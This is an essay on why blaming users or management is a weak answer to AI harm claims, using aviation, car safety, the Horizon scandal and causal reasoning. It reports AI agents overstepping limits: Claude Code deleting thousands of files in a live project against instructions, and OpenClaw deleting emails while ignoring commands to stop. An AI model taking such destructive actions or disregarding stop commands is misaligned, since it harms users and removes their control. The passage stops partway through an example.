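# Why "it's a management problem, just use the AI properly" is a weak reply to claims that AI causes harm

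## What does the reply say, and who gives it?

When somebody reports that an AI system has caused harm, a common reply blames the user's lack of skill or care, or the organisation's poor management, rather than the AI. Programmers, companies, consultants and people with no technical background all give this reply. Its short forms include "skill issue", "user error" and "it's a management problem". Whether the reply is right matters because anybody who accepts it will put money and effort into training and rules, and will probably leave the AI system as it is.

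### The deleted files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, had erased 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds.

Claude Code runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large body of text to predict what text comes next. It writes by predicting one small piece, or "token", at a time. "An LLM is a token generator", said Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, in a March 2026 interview transcribed in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, Autoresearch and the Loopy Era of AI*. On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is an AI system that also chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands on a computer. The programmer Simon Willison describes the basic design as a loop in which a small program prompts the model and runs any tool the model requests. Unlike a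 chatbot's wrong answer, which has no effect until a person acts on it, an agent's wrong command can take effect at once.

The developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the instructions were to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten repairs went well, but the last required the agent to rebuild the "mirror", the copy on which it tested its changes. According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. That mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed the links and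 deleted files in the live project. The log listed 55,550 deleted files, and only 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror. The script also wrecked the local history in Git, the program that stores earlier versions of a project. The agent then sent the developer a message that included the words "I broke something". All of this rests on the developer's own account, and Antipov notes that nobody independent had confirmed the scale of the loss.

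The post drew more than 1,400 comments in five days. According to 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* (2026), most of them blamed the loss on neglect of basic safety rules. The developer admitted to having no current copy of the project in a remote repository, meaning one on somebody else's server. A bot that summarises Reddit threads reported that commenters unanimously took a similar view. The page description for *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reads "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees", using slang for taking a foolish risk and suffering the result.

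The commenters had a point, since remote copies are cheap, the advice to keep them is much older than AI, and a current one would have made the loss far less serious. But the developer had also told the agent to keep away from the originals. And the "sandbox" that the makers describe, which limits the files a command can reach, does not work on Windows unless the user has installed WSL2, an add-on for running Linux. A month earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* had described a similar loss, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* had described another. Repeated losses don't by themselves show who is at fault, since users can repeat a mistake as easily as software can.

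### Who gives the reply, and why

Companies give this reply to defend their products. Amazon blamed "user error" for a service interruption that the *Financial Times* had linked to an AI coding tool, and OpenAI, in a court filing quoted by TechSpot, argued that "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to a teenager's death. Companies have an obvious interest in saying this, but they also have a serious argument. A great many customers use the same product without being harmed, so something about the affected customer or setting must account for the difference. This does explain why one customer was harmed and another wasn't, but the product may still have a fault that only some customers run into.

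Consultants tend to attribute the trouble to the organisation. In *AI Adoption Problems Are No Longer A Tech Issue*, the consultant Jared Navarre writes that with AI, "adoption is constrained by culture". His reason is that when ordinary business software goes down, somebody notices and files a ticket, whereas an AI system can be fully available and still give badly flawed results. A firm therefore needs people who take ownership of the system's judgments and feel free to raise the alarm. This is good advice, but the firm needs that culture to compensate for a property of the AI, which can fail without appearing to fail.

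Kieran Snyder, a former chief executive of the software company Textio, goes further in *In an AI world, all mistakes are people mistakes*, arguing that people choose what the system should optimise, what data it gets and where its limits lie. If a marketing campaign made with AI breaches copyright because nobody checked the policy on training sources, "that's a people oversight, not a model glitch". This reasoning is useful for finding somebody who can act, but it is too broad as a theory of causes. People decided to build and switch on every machine, so by the same reasoning no machine has ever contributed to a failure. The slogan therefore gives us no way to distinguish harms that needed AI from harms that did not.

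Skilled users also give this reply. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, reports how thoroughly Karpathy has handed programming over to agents. In the same interview, Karpathy says that when the agents fail, it feels to a large extent like a "skill issue": the capability exists and "you just haven't found a way to string together what's available". The evidence for this view is personal but not negligible. People who work with agents all day find that clearer instructions or a better memory tool turn a failure into a success, and they see others get results that they can't yet get. But Karpathy was talking about failed tasks, not damage. Part of his skill also lies in limiting what he uses agents for. He said he had not given his home agent access to his email and calendar because he was "still a little bit suspicious" of something so new.

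The programmer Thomas Ptacek gives a different reason in an essay that Willison excerpts in *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2025). Ptacek writes that programmers who cannot cope with the dull code a language model generates have a "skills issue", because "You've always been responsible for what you merge to main", meaning whatever they add to the official version of a program. This rule about responsibility is clear and predates AI. In *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, the critic Ludic takes this to be the defence that enthusiasts offer for any failing method, which is that the people who complain are doing it wrong.

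The reply is also common among non-experts with nothing to sell. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 non-experts, and 17 of them pointed to problematic human uses of AI. One said, "That's a people problem". When Banks showed them invented conversations in which an AI behaved badly, the more practised users often faulted the person's prompting. Yet when Banks asked directly how AI can be bad, all but two of the 28 gave examples of bad behaviour by the AI itself. The sample is small and a single analyst coded it, so the proportions can't be generalised to the public. But the interviews show that the same person can fault both the people using AI and the AI itself without being confused.

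Most of these versions rely on somebody checking the machine's work, but people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person may act on a wrong output, or may overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. The lapse is the user's, but the machine contributes to it, because a long run of good results gives people a reason to relax. The files were deleted after ten repairs without trouble, though no account records whether those repairs made the developer less watchful. Any check would have had to come before the script ran, since 103 seconds left little time to catch the problem afterwards.

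### Four claims in one

The people quoted above do not all make the same claim. The reply, as people commonly use it, combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | What bears on it in the deleted-files case |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention claim | Better use would have prevented this harm | A current remote copy would have made the files recoverable |
| Causal claim | The AI was not a cause | The agent wrote and ran the script that erased the files |
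| Blame claim | The user or manager is at fault | The developer kept no remote copy, but did tell the agent to leave the originals alone |
| Remedy claim | The cure is training or better management | Backups limit the loss; a sandbox on Windows could stop the deletion |

Ptacek's argument supports the blame claim but doesn't address causes. Navarre's supports the remedy claim. The commenters on Reddit had excellent evidence for the prevention claim, and many readers will have come away believing the other three as well.

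A small change to the case shows why they should not. Suppose the developer had copied the project to a remote server every evening, which would have satisfied most of the critics, and the script ran at four in the afternoon and destroyed that day's work. Hourly copies would have saved the work, so the prevention claim is still true. The causal claim is false because the agent's script erased the work. The blame claim is also false, because the developer took the customary precaution and gave a clear instruction, which the script violated. The remedy claim is false too if the makers can extend the sandbox to ordinary Windows machines. That change would protect careful and careless users alike, whereas training would have to reach every user, and each would have to follow it every day.

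It is easy to slip from the prevention claim to the causal claim because harms usually need several conditions at once. A fire, for example, needs a spark and something to burn. Even if clearing away the dry leaves would have prevented the fire, the spark was still a cause.

The prevention claim also becomes trivially true if not using the AI counts as using it better. Following the advice in the title of TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* would certainly have saved the files, but an agent that isn't allowed to run commands is hardly an agent. The claim is persuasive only if its defender names the better way of working before the outcome is known and ordinary users can follow it.

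The causal claim can also be false when the blame and remedy claims look right. Snyder imagines a sales leader who makes the team use an AI tool that writes "absolute dreck". The blame and remedy claims look right because the manager could see the quality of the output and insisted anyway, but the bad text still came from the tool. Some people who work on these disputes decline to choose a single remedy. Willison (2026), for example, passes on the advice to treat the quarrel between AI enthusiasts and sceptics as a challenge for both leadership and engineering. One reason given is that teams now ship code faster than engineers can read it, at a pace that managers set and AI makes possible.

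A randomised trial can show whether better use prevents a harm. Simply comparing careful users with careless ones can mislead, because careful users may also have easier tasks, better equipment or more time. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who receives something, such as a training course, and who does not. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in every other respect, so a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the course. Suppose researchers give 200 programmers the same agent and randomly assign 100 of them to a course on using it safely. If 20 of the untrained programmers lose data and only 5 of the trained ones do, the course prevents about three quarters of the losses, and the rest happen despite the training. This trial would not test whether the agent causes the losses, because everybody in it had the agent. To test that,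 researchers would need another trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without the agent.

### Which harms

People blame AI for very different kinds of harm, and the reply works better for some than for others. The four most relevant here are errors, lost data, lost skills and damage to users' health.

The reply is strongest when the harm is lost data. The precaution is well known, costs little, and works whatever caused the deletion. But some precautions fail in ways a user could not easily foresee. 24 Канал describes how Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, first tried the agent OpenClaw on a test mailbox, where it behaved correctly. When she moved it to her main mailbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her commands to stop.

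When an AI makes errors, much depends on whether the user can recognise them. A programmer can check the code by reading and running it. One of Banks's interviewees asked a language model how to use jumper cables and got confidently worded instructions that left out the right way to connect them and the need to start one of the cars. Someone who has to ask how to jump-start a car is unlikely to notice what is missing.

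The reply works less well for lost skills. Some of Banks's participants worried that AI makes people lazy or stops them thinking. If it does, this may happen through use that everyone would call competent. A person delegates the work and gets a good result, but no longer gets the practice that maintained the skill. Telling that person to use the AI better could mean telling them to use it less, which people who say "skill issue" don't usually mean.

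The reply faces a further difficulty when AI damages a user's health, because the person who is supposed to take care is also the one who gets hurt. In one of Banks's invented conversations, a person who has had a rough day asks for encouragement, and the AI suggests that they may be a failure. Sixteen of the 28 participants judged this bad behaviour by the AI. Some of the others answered that nobody should use an AI as a therapist, which is the prevention form of the reply. That may well be sensible advice, but a person in distress may be unable to follow it, and a child may never have heard it.

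## Was the same said of earlier machines?

People gave this reply about aeroplanes, cars and accounting software long before AI. In the histories below, the authorities or the makers first blamed the operator, and better evidence later showed that the machine had contributed to the harm.

### Pilot error

During the Second World War, crews of the American B-17, B-25 and P-47 often landed safely and then retracted the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps, the wing panels that give extra lift at low speed. Accident reports increasingly used the term "pilot error", and the usual remedy was to choose better pilots and train them harder. Fitts (1947), in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, wrote that psychologists had concentrated on selecting and training men to use existing equipment rather than on designing it.

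In 1943 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis got the job of finding out why crews kept retracting their wheels after landing. According to *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997), he immediately noticed that the wheel and flap controls sat side by side and were identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47, a transport plane, they were apart and worked differently, and its copilots never made this mistake. Chapanis's solution was to put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap control. Crews of the modified planes stopped making the mistake.

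The change is persuasive because nobody had to become more careful. But Roscoe relied largely on recollection and gives no accident counts, and C-47 crews did different work from bomber crews. The laboratory evidence is firmer. In a chapter of the volume Fitts edited, Joseph Weitz describes asking people to pull one of four knobs in response to coloured lights, then rearranging the knobs after eight trials. Over the next eight trials, people whose knobs differed in shape and colour made about 10 errors each, compared with about 33 for people whose knobs all looked and felt the same. With 25 people in each group, that gap was far too large to be luck. Distinctive knobs still led to fewer errors when Weitz hid them behind a screen.

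After the war Paul Fitts and Richard Jones collected 460 accounts of errors in using cockpit controls. In about half, the pilot had operated the wrong control. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) quotes their description of the customary division of labour, in which engineers answered for mechanical failures and those in charge of selection, training and operations answered for pilots' errors. Engineers therefore had little reason to investigate a pilot's mistake. Yet practically all pilots reported making errors with the controls, "regardless of experience or skill".

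Fitts and Jones reached a similar conclusion about 270 errors in reading instruments, in the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). Misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet accounted for 13% of the errors. Pilots at every level of experience misread their instruments, which was good evidence against the idea that only poor pilots made such mistakes. Because Fitts and Jones collected accounts of errors and did not count flights, they could not tell whether novices made errors more often than veterans. They thought better design could remove most of these errors, but only after much more research.

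Relying on better pilots also became impractical. In *Lectures on Men and Machines*, Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947) explained that air forces could select pilots to suit the plane while aircraft were few, but had to find or design planes to suit the pilots once they needed pilots in large numbers. A company that sells a product to the general public can hardly select its users.

### Reckless drivers

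In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the car industry's account of road deaths. As *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, the industry held that crashes were isolated incidents caused by human recklessness, and were therefore a matter for drivers, traffic police and road designers rather than carmakers.

Nader could accept that drivers make mistakes. Much of his book concerns the "second collision", in which the people in a car hit its interior after the car hits something else. Even if the driver is entirely to blame for the first collision, the carmaker designed the interior that the driver hits. Chapanis, who by then advised industry, recalled in his memoirs that he told the president of Chrysler that a pointed steering column was "a spear aimed at the driver's heart", and that the president answered, "Doc, it'll sell" (Association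 for Psychological Science, *Alphonse Chapanis*).

Nader's general argument about design has held up well, though he was not right about everything. In 1972 the US government reported that the Chevrolet Corvair, the book's most famous target, had handled about as well as comparable cars in its tests. A 1966 law gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012, with the yearly figure rising from 115 to 27,621. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) attributes 561,460 of the lives saved to seat belts, air bags, safer steering columns and other features that protect people once a crash has begun, whether or not the driver is a good one.

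NHTSA had to estimate how many people would have died without the technologies. It also left out the effects of safer roads and of campaigns to change how people drive, so we cannot use its figures to judge whether design did more than driver education. Seat belts, which account for more than half of the lives saved, only work if manufacturers fit them and people wear them. By 2012, 86% of people wore them. Design therefore cannot be credited with the whole gain.

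### The missing money at the Post Office

In 1999 the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If the branch had less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the branch manager, who was usually a self-employed shopkeeper. Between 1999 and 2015 British courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Some of the managers went to prison, and many others used up their savings to repay money that had never gone missing.

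A fault discovered in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, shows how a shortfall could arise. The manager was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash when the screen seemed to freeze, so they pressed Enter several more times. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and its records then showed the branch holding £24,000 that did not exist. Most people press a key again when nothing seems to happen, and the same fault had affected dozens of other branches. Even so, an investigator could easily have put the shortfall down to user error, because the manager had pressed Enter too many times.

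A group of 555 claimants, led by the former branch manager Alan Bates, took the Post Office to court. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls many times. Fujitsu's own records of known errors were important evidence, and branch managers could not have consulted them. The judge also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the manager's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

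Some of the shortfalls were presumably real, since branches had lost money through theft and mistakes before Horizon. But a shortfall on the screen was not good evidence that anybody had taken the money.

The Post Office's managers also did much of the harm. They chose to prosecute, and the helpline told some callers that nobody else was having trouble. English law made matters worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. It is therefore largely right to call Horizon a management scandal. Better managers would have prevented the convictions, but so would better software, because without the false shortfalls there would have been no missing money to accuse these people of taking.

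### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system at the expense of the nearest human operator. The branch managers fit this description well.

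One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. The car, a Volvo, also had its own automatic brakes, but these were off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites an assessment that they would have stopped the car in time.

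But the driver was partly at fault. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down just before the impact. In their final report, the investigators gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety oversight as a contributing factor. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's idea still applies when the operator is at fault, because it is a warning against treating that fault as the whole explanation, particularly when the job is one that people do badly. Elish points to decades of research showing that people perform poorly when they must watch an automated system for a long time and then take over suddenly.

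Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and a newspaper blamed a "Computer Mistake" in its headline. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months on the causes. The Reddit users who blamed the owner of the deleted files did so within days, before anybody had investigated.

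### Are tools neutral?

The reply also has a philosophical version, which is that tools have no values of their own, so anything good or bad about their effects comes from people. The best-known example is the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people".

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this thesis in a 2014 essay named after the slogan. Pitt argues that values are things people hold and act on. We can measure a bridge's height or weigh its stones, but we can't find a value by inspecting it. He also rejects the idea that the bridge contains its designer's values, because many people with different aims work on any large object, and others then use it for their own purposes. Pitt concedes that values influence designers' decisions, but denies that the values end up in the object.

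Langdon Winner had argued the opposite in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His most famous example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. The planner Robert Moses supposedly built them low to keep out buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed this story, partly because the rules already kept buses off those roads. Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is stronger. The machine was so expensive that it suited only large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner concedes that nobody plotted this outcome, and that a machine's effects depend heavily on the society around it. He objects to people who conclude from this that the machine itself doesn't matter.

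Pitt can agree with Winner that a low bridge has consequences, such as stopping buses. They disagree about whether stopping buses is a value the bridge has.

For that reason, the thesis is little help in showing that a machine did not contribute to a harm. Suppose Pitt is right, and a crew retracts the wheels by mistake on one landing in 200 with identical levers and one in 2,000 with distinctive ones. Over 10,000 landings, the identical levers lead to 50 accidents and the distinctive ones to 5. Neither set of levers has values, and the crew always means well, but the identical levers result in 45 more accidents.

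The same is true when the user means harm. DeCosse's *Time to Re-Think a Bad Slogan* grants that a mass shooter chooses to kill and that the gun does not kill by itself, but objects that owning a gun can shape a person's habits, whether towards responsible care or towards violence. Even someone who rejects that claim should accept that an attacker can usually kill more people with a rifle than with a knife. The slogan is a reasonable answer to who is to blame, but it leaves open how many people would have died if the attacker had used a different weapon.

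### When training worked

People who call for better training are sometimes right. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, killing ten people. The captain had been preoccupied with a landing-gear problem, and the other crew members had not made it clear enough how little fuel was left. Airlines responded with training that became known as crew resource management, which requires no new aircraft. It teaches captains to invite challenges and share out the work, and junior crew to speak up until somebody listens.

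Airline crashes are so rare that it is hard to measure how many this training has prevented. There are better figures for a related course in pilot judgement. In a 1991 circular, *Aeronautical Decision Making*, the US Federal Aviation Administration reported that pilots who had taken the course made about 10 to 50% fewer errors of judgement in flight tests than pilots who had not. One company, which flew about 400,000 hours a year, cut its accident rate by 54% after adopting the training. It may have made other improvements at the same time, but the flight tests also suggest that the training helped.

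Discipline can help too. Bohn (2013), in *Not flying by the book*, considers flying by standard procedures "unambiguously superior" to the older methods when air forces implement it properly. Experienced pilots often resisted it because they preferred their own skill and judgement. Roscoe thinks that design can make the largest and most sudden difference, but that managers can improve selection and training more readily. An airline can change its training without waiting for a new cockpit, just as a firm can change its rules for using an AI system it cannot redesign.

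Training probably worked here because the Portland crew lacked a habit that a course could teach. It had done little about the wheels and flaps, where the bomber crews already knew which control was which but picked the wrong one under pressure. Telling them the difference again would not have helped much.

### What the history can prove about AI

These histories are good evidence that sensible people can confidently blame users and be wrong. They also give us a reason to distrust any verdict of user error that someone reaches before examining the machine. But we cannot estimate from them how often the reply is wrong, because they are not a random sample. The Horizon case is famous because the managers were innocent, and a case where the user really was at fault rarely gets that much attention.

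What was true of a cockpit may also not be true of a language model. Even among older machines, only some of the findings carried over. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the wartime categories to cars and computers, and the categories for control errors fitted better than those for errors in reading instruments. Chapanis could find the fault by looking at two switches. An AI agent can handle ten repairs well and then delete the project on the eleventh, and no part of it is as easy to inspect as a switch. But a maker can often change an AI model for all its users at once, while the air force had to modify its planes one by one.

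So the evidence has to come from AI systems themselves. Researchers can change the system while the users stay the same, as Chapanis did with the levers, or train the users while the system stays the same, as the airlines did with their crews.

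## How can the explanations be told apart?

People who argue about an AI incident usually offer one of three kinds of explanation. A user explanation traces the harm to the skill, care or choices of the person using the AI. A management explanation traces it to an organisation's rules, incentives, staffing or culture, and would apply to other tools too. An AI-specific explanation needs some property of the AI system to explain why the harm occurred, or was so frequent or severe. All three can be true of the same incident, so choosing between AI and management as the cause is often a false choice.

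### Causes that work together

Epidemiologists dealt with this problem long before AI, because most diseases have several causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a disease event as something earlier without which the event would not have happened when it did, all else being equal. A complete set of such conditions, with no unnecessary ones, is called a sufficient cause. A light, for example, needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb as well as a switch, but we tend to think of the switch as the only cause because it is usually the last thing to change.

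The deleted files fit this model well. The loss required the script, the links to the live project, the agent's freedom to delete files there, and the lack of a current remote copy. If any one of these had been absent, the developer would still have had the project. A commenter who blames the missing copy and one who blames the script are both naming a real cause, and neither has shown that the other is wrong.

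The geneticist Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is deciding between alternative causes. When Horizon showed a shortfall, for example, investigators needed to know whether cash was missing or the software had made an error. The second is working out how much each cause contributed, which may make no sense when the causes interact. If two men lay bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin points out, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and brick. It would be equally absurd to say that the agent did 60% of the deleting and the missing copy did 40%.

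### A worked example

We can still ask how much harm each remedy would prevent. Suppose that software firms differ only in whether they are badly run and whether they use AI. The table gives invented numbers of serious incidents per 1,000 software changes.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Well run | 2 | 5 |
| Badly run | 4 | 15 |

Bad management alone adds 2 incidents, and AI alone adds 3. If the effects only added up, a badly run firm with AI would have 7 incidents (the 2 at a well-run firm without AI, plus 2, plus 3), but it has 15. The other 8 are the interaction, meaning the harm that two causes do together beyond the sum of what each does alone. Using the table's figures directly, the interaction is 15 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 8.

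The badly run firm with AI has 13 more incidents than the well-run firm without it. Removing the AI would cut the rate from 15 to 4, preventing 11 of the 13, or 85%. Fixing the management would cut it from 15 to 5, preventing 10, or 77%. The shares add up to 162% because either remedy alone would prevent the 8 incidents that come from combining AI with bad management.

A case of cancer can have several causes, so the percentages attributable to each cause can add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute in which critics overlooked this. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics objected that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes left much less than 40%. The estimate may have been too high, but this was a bad reason for thinking so. Someone who finds that poor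 code review contributed to 80% of a firm's AI incidents would make the same mistake by concluding that the AI contributed to at most 20%.

In the invented example, good management reduces incidents nearly as much as removing the AI does, and it lets the firm keep any benefits of the AI. This is a strong argument for improving management first. But the well-run firm still has 3 more incidents per 1,000 changes with AI than without it (5 rather than 2). Firms may also make more changes once they have AI. If a well-run firm goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,000 when it adopts AI, its incidents rise from 2 a month to 15.

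Whether an analyst finds an interaction can depend on whether they compare ratios or differences. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for drinkers, 4 for smokers and 12 for people who do both. Drinking triples the rate whether or not people smoke, so a statistical model based on ratios would show no interaction. But the rate for people who do both is 6 higher than the separate effects would add up to. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, discuss the difference between interaction in a statistical model and causal interaction, which includes cases that need both factors. For preventing incidents, differences are more useful than ratios because they show how many incidents a remedy would prevent.

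### The answer depends on the comparison

Some chickens develop yellow shanks, or lower legs, but only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. Rothman and Greenland use this example to show how two sensible people can reach opposite conclusions. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees that only one develops yellow shanks, and concludes that the condition is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds white corn, and concludes that the cause is diet. Both are right about what makes the difference on their own farm.

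Suppose a consultant visits many firms that use the same AI. Some have 15 incidents per 1,000 changes and others have 5, and the AI can't explain the difference because they all have it. Now suppose an engineer has spent ten years at one badly run firm, where the rate rose from 4 to 15 when the AI arrived. The managers were just as bad before, so bad management alone can't explain the rise. The consultant and the engineer can both be right, because the consultant is explaining why some firms have more incidents than others, and the engineer is explaining why one firm has more than it used to.

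Companies make the same comparison as the consultant when they point to all their unharmed customers. In the example, that comparison would miss the 3 extra incidents at well-run firms.

Lewontin makes this point more generally about the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the differences within a population according to their sources. The results depend on which population the researcher studies. If every firm used the same AI, the AI would account for none of the variation between firms, however many incidents it caused. The same would be true of management if every firm were equally badly run.

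We also can't infer from the shares of variation what would fix the problem. Lewontin notes that a trait can be entirely heritable in one population, yet a simple change in the environment might still alter it completely. For example, phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability, but a suitable diet can prevent the disability. So even if management explained every difference between firms, the best remedy might be to change the AI.

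Intuition is a poor guide to how much each cause matters. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge stories in which a user and an AI both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack the accounts, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 on average and the user's at 42. When the user ordered the hacking, they rated the AI's role at 62 and the user's at 82. Yet when participants in this second case estimated how likely the losses would have been without the user and without the AI, the two estimates did not clearly differ. Their causal ratings apparently reflected something besides what would have prevented the harm, perhaps who had acted freely.

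Carro and Lagnado also found that adding the AI's developer to the story lowered people's ratings of the user's causal role but not of the AI's. Mentioning the developer does not change how many thefts a more careful user would prevent, although people's ratings may reflect a reasonable way to think about responsibility.

### How the reply becomes untestable

Evidence can refute the claim that proper use prevents a harm, unless its defenders count every failure as improper use. The philosopher Antony Flew called this kind of move the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. Somebody says that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge, hears about a Scotsman who does, and answers that no true Scotsman would. Nothing that Scots eat could now prove the claim wrong, so we can no longer learn anything from it about what they eat.

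Critics who blame poor management can add a new requirement after each failure. After one data loss they ask for a remote backup, and after the next they ask for hourly backups. If an AI agent then deletes the hourly backups too, they say nobody should have given it access to them. All of this may be good advice, but the critics have no evidence that proper use prevents the harm, because they extended the definition of proper use each time it failed.

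The claim is testable only if its defenders describe proper use before they know the outcome. The description must also be specific, such as "keep a current copy on another server." "Give clear instructions" is too vague, because once something has gone wrong, almost any instruction looks as if it could have been clearer.

Ordinary users must also be able to follow the rules for proper use. "Read every command before it runs" is a definite rule, but an agent can produce commands faster than a person can read them, and few people stay alert through hundreds of harmless ones. A firm can test whether the rule is realistic by asking its staff to follow it for a month and counting how many do. If only one in twenty manages it, following the rule may still be safe, but the rule will do little to protect most users.

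Finally, somebody must be able to check, without relying on the outcome, whether a person used the AI properly. After a failure, people have motives to misremember what they did. Trussell (2011), in *Contraceptive failure in the United States*, suspects that some women overreport using contraception when they conceived so that they can blame the method. A product's maker has the opposite motive, to blame the user. With AI, server logs could show who kept copies of their data, and whoever reads the logs should not know which users lost data.

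People who blame the AI need to accept similar limits. If they argue that a good enough AI would have anticipated any mistake by any user, no evidence could count against their claim either. They should name the property of the AI they think caused the harm and predict what will happen if the maker changes it.

### Perfect use and typical use

Researchers who study contraception have long reported two failure rates for the same product, one for perfect use and one for typical use. Trussell defines perfect use as following a specified set of rules consistently. Typical use includes whatever people do when they think they are using a method, and Trussell calls it "a very elastic concept". For example, a woman might report using the pill even though she ran out months ago.

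*Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative* (Sanders, Carter and colleagues, 2026) compares published contraceptive failure rates with those from a Utah programme that gave people a great deal of support. The figures are pregnancies per 100 users in the first year.

| Method | Perfect use | Typical use | Typical use with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 0.3 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
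| Injection | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Male condom | 2.0 | 13.0 | 1.9 |
| Implant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Someone choosing a contraceptive would be unwise to ignore the pill's 7% failure rate in typical use, even though its manufacturer can truthfully say that it hardly ever fails with proper use. According to Trussell, the gap between the perfect-use and typical-use rates depends on how hard a method is to use perfectly and how likely it is to fail when people don't. Design affects both. A pill user has to remember to take it every day, whereas an implant needs no daily attention, which is why its published rates are the same for perfect and typical use. A large gap is therefore not good evidence that users are unusually careless. An AI agent would have a large gap if its users had to read hundreds of commands and a single oversight could destroy a project.

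Better support seems to narrow the gap. The programme gave people counselling based on their own priorities, their chosen method on the same day, and free supplies and refills. Pill users had a failure rate of 1.9%, compared with 7% in the national estimate, although the pill itself was the same. People who explain AI harm as a management problem should hope for a similar result with AI. Even so, 1.9% was still about six times the failure rate for perfect use.

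The comparison should be treated with caution because it was not randomised, participants knew that researchers were following them, and some who became pregnant may have dropped out. Only 52 people chose condoms, so the condom figure is very uncertain. The implant did worse than in the published estimates. Sanders and colleagues think this may be because they searched medical and birth records as well as asking participants. A firm that looks harder for AI failures will probably also find more.

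Dividing the failures that happen during proper use by all users, instead of only those who follow the rules, is an easy way to make proper use look safer than it is. Trussell writes that virtually all published rates of "method failure" are too low, and criticises some researchers for including all use in the calculation instead of only perfect use. Suppose 1,000 people use an agent, 200 of them follow all the rules, and 4 of those 200 lose data. The failure rate with proper use is 4 in 200, or 2%. A company that divides the 4 by all 1,000 users will report 0.4%.

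### Everyone, or only those who complied?

Researchers face a similar choice when they run a trial of training. In another version of the invented trial of 200 programmers, 20 of the 100 untrained programmers lose data. Of the 100 who take the safety course, 60 follow its rules, and 3 of those 60 lose data. The other 40 ignore the rules, and 7 of them lose data.

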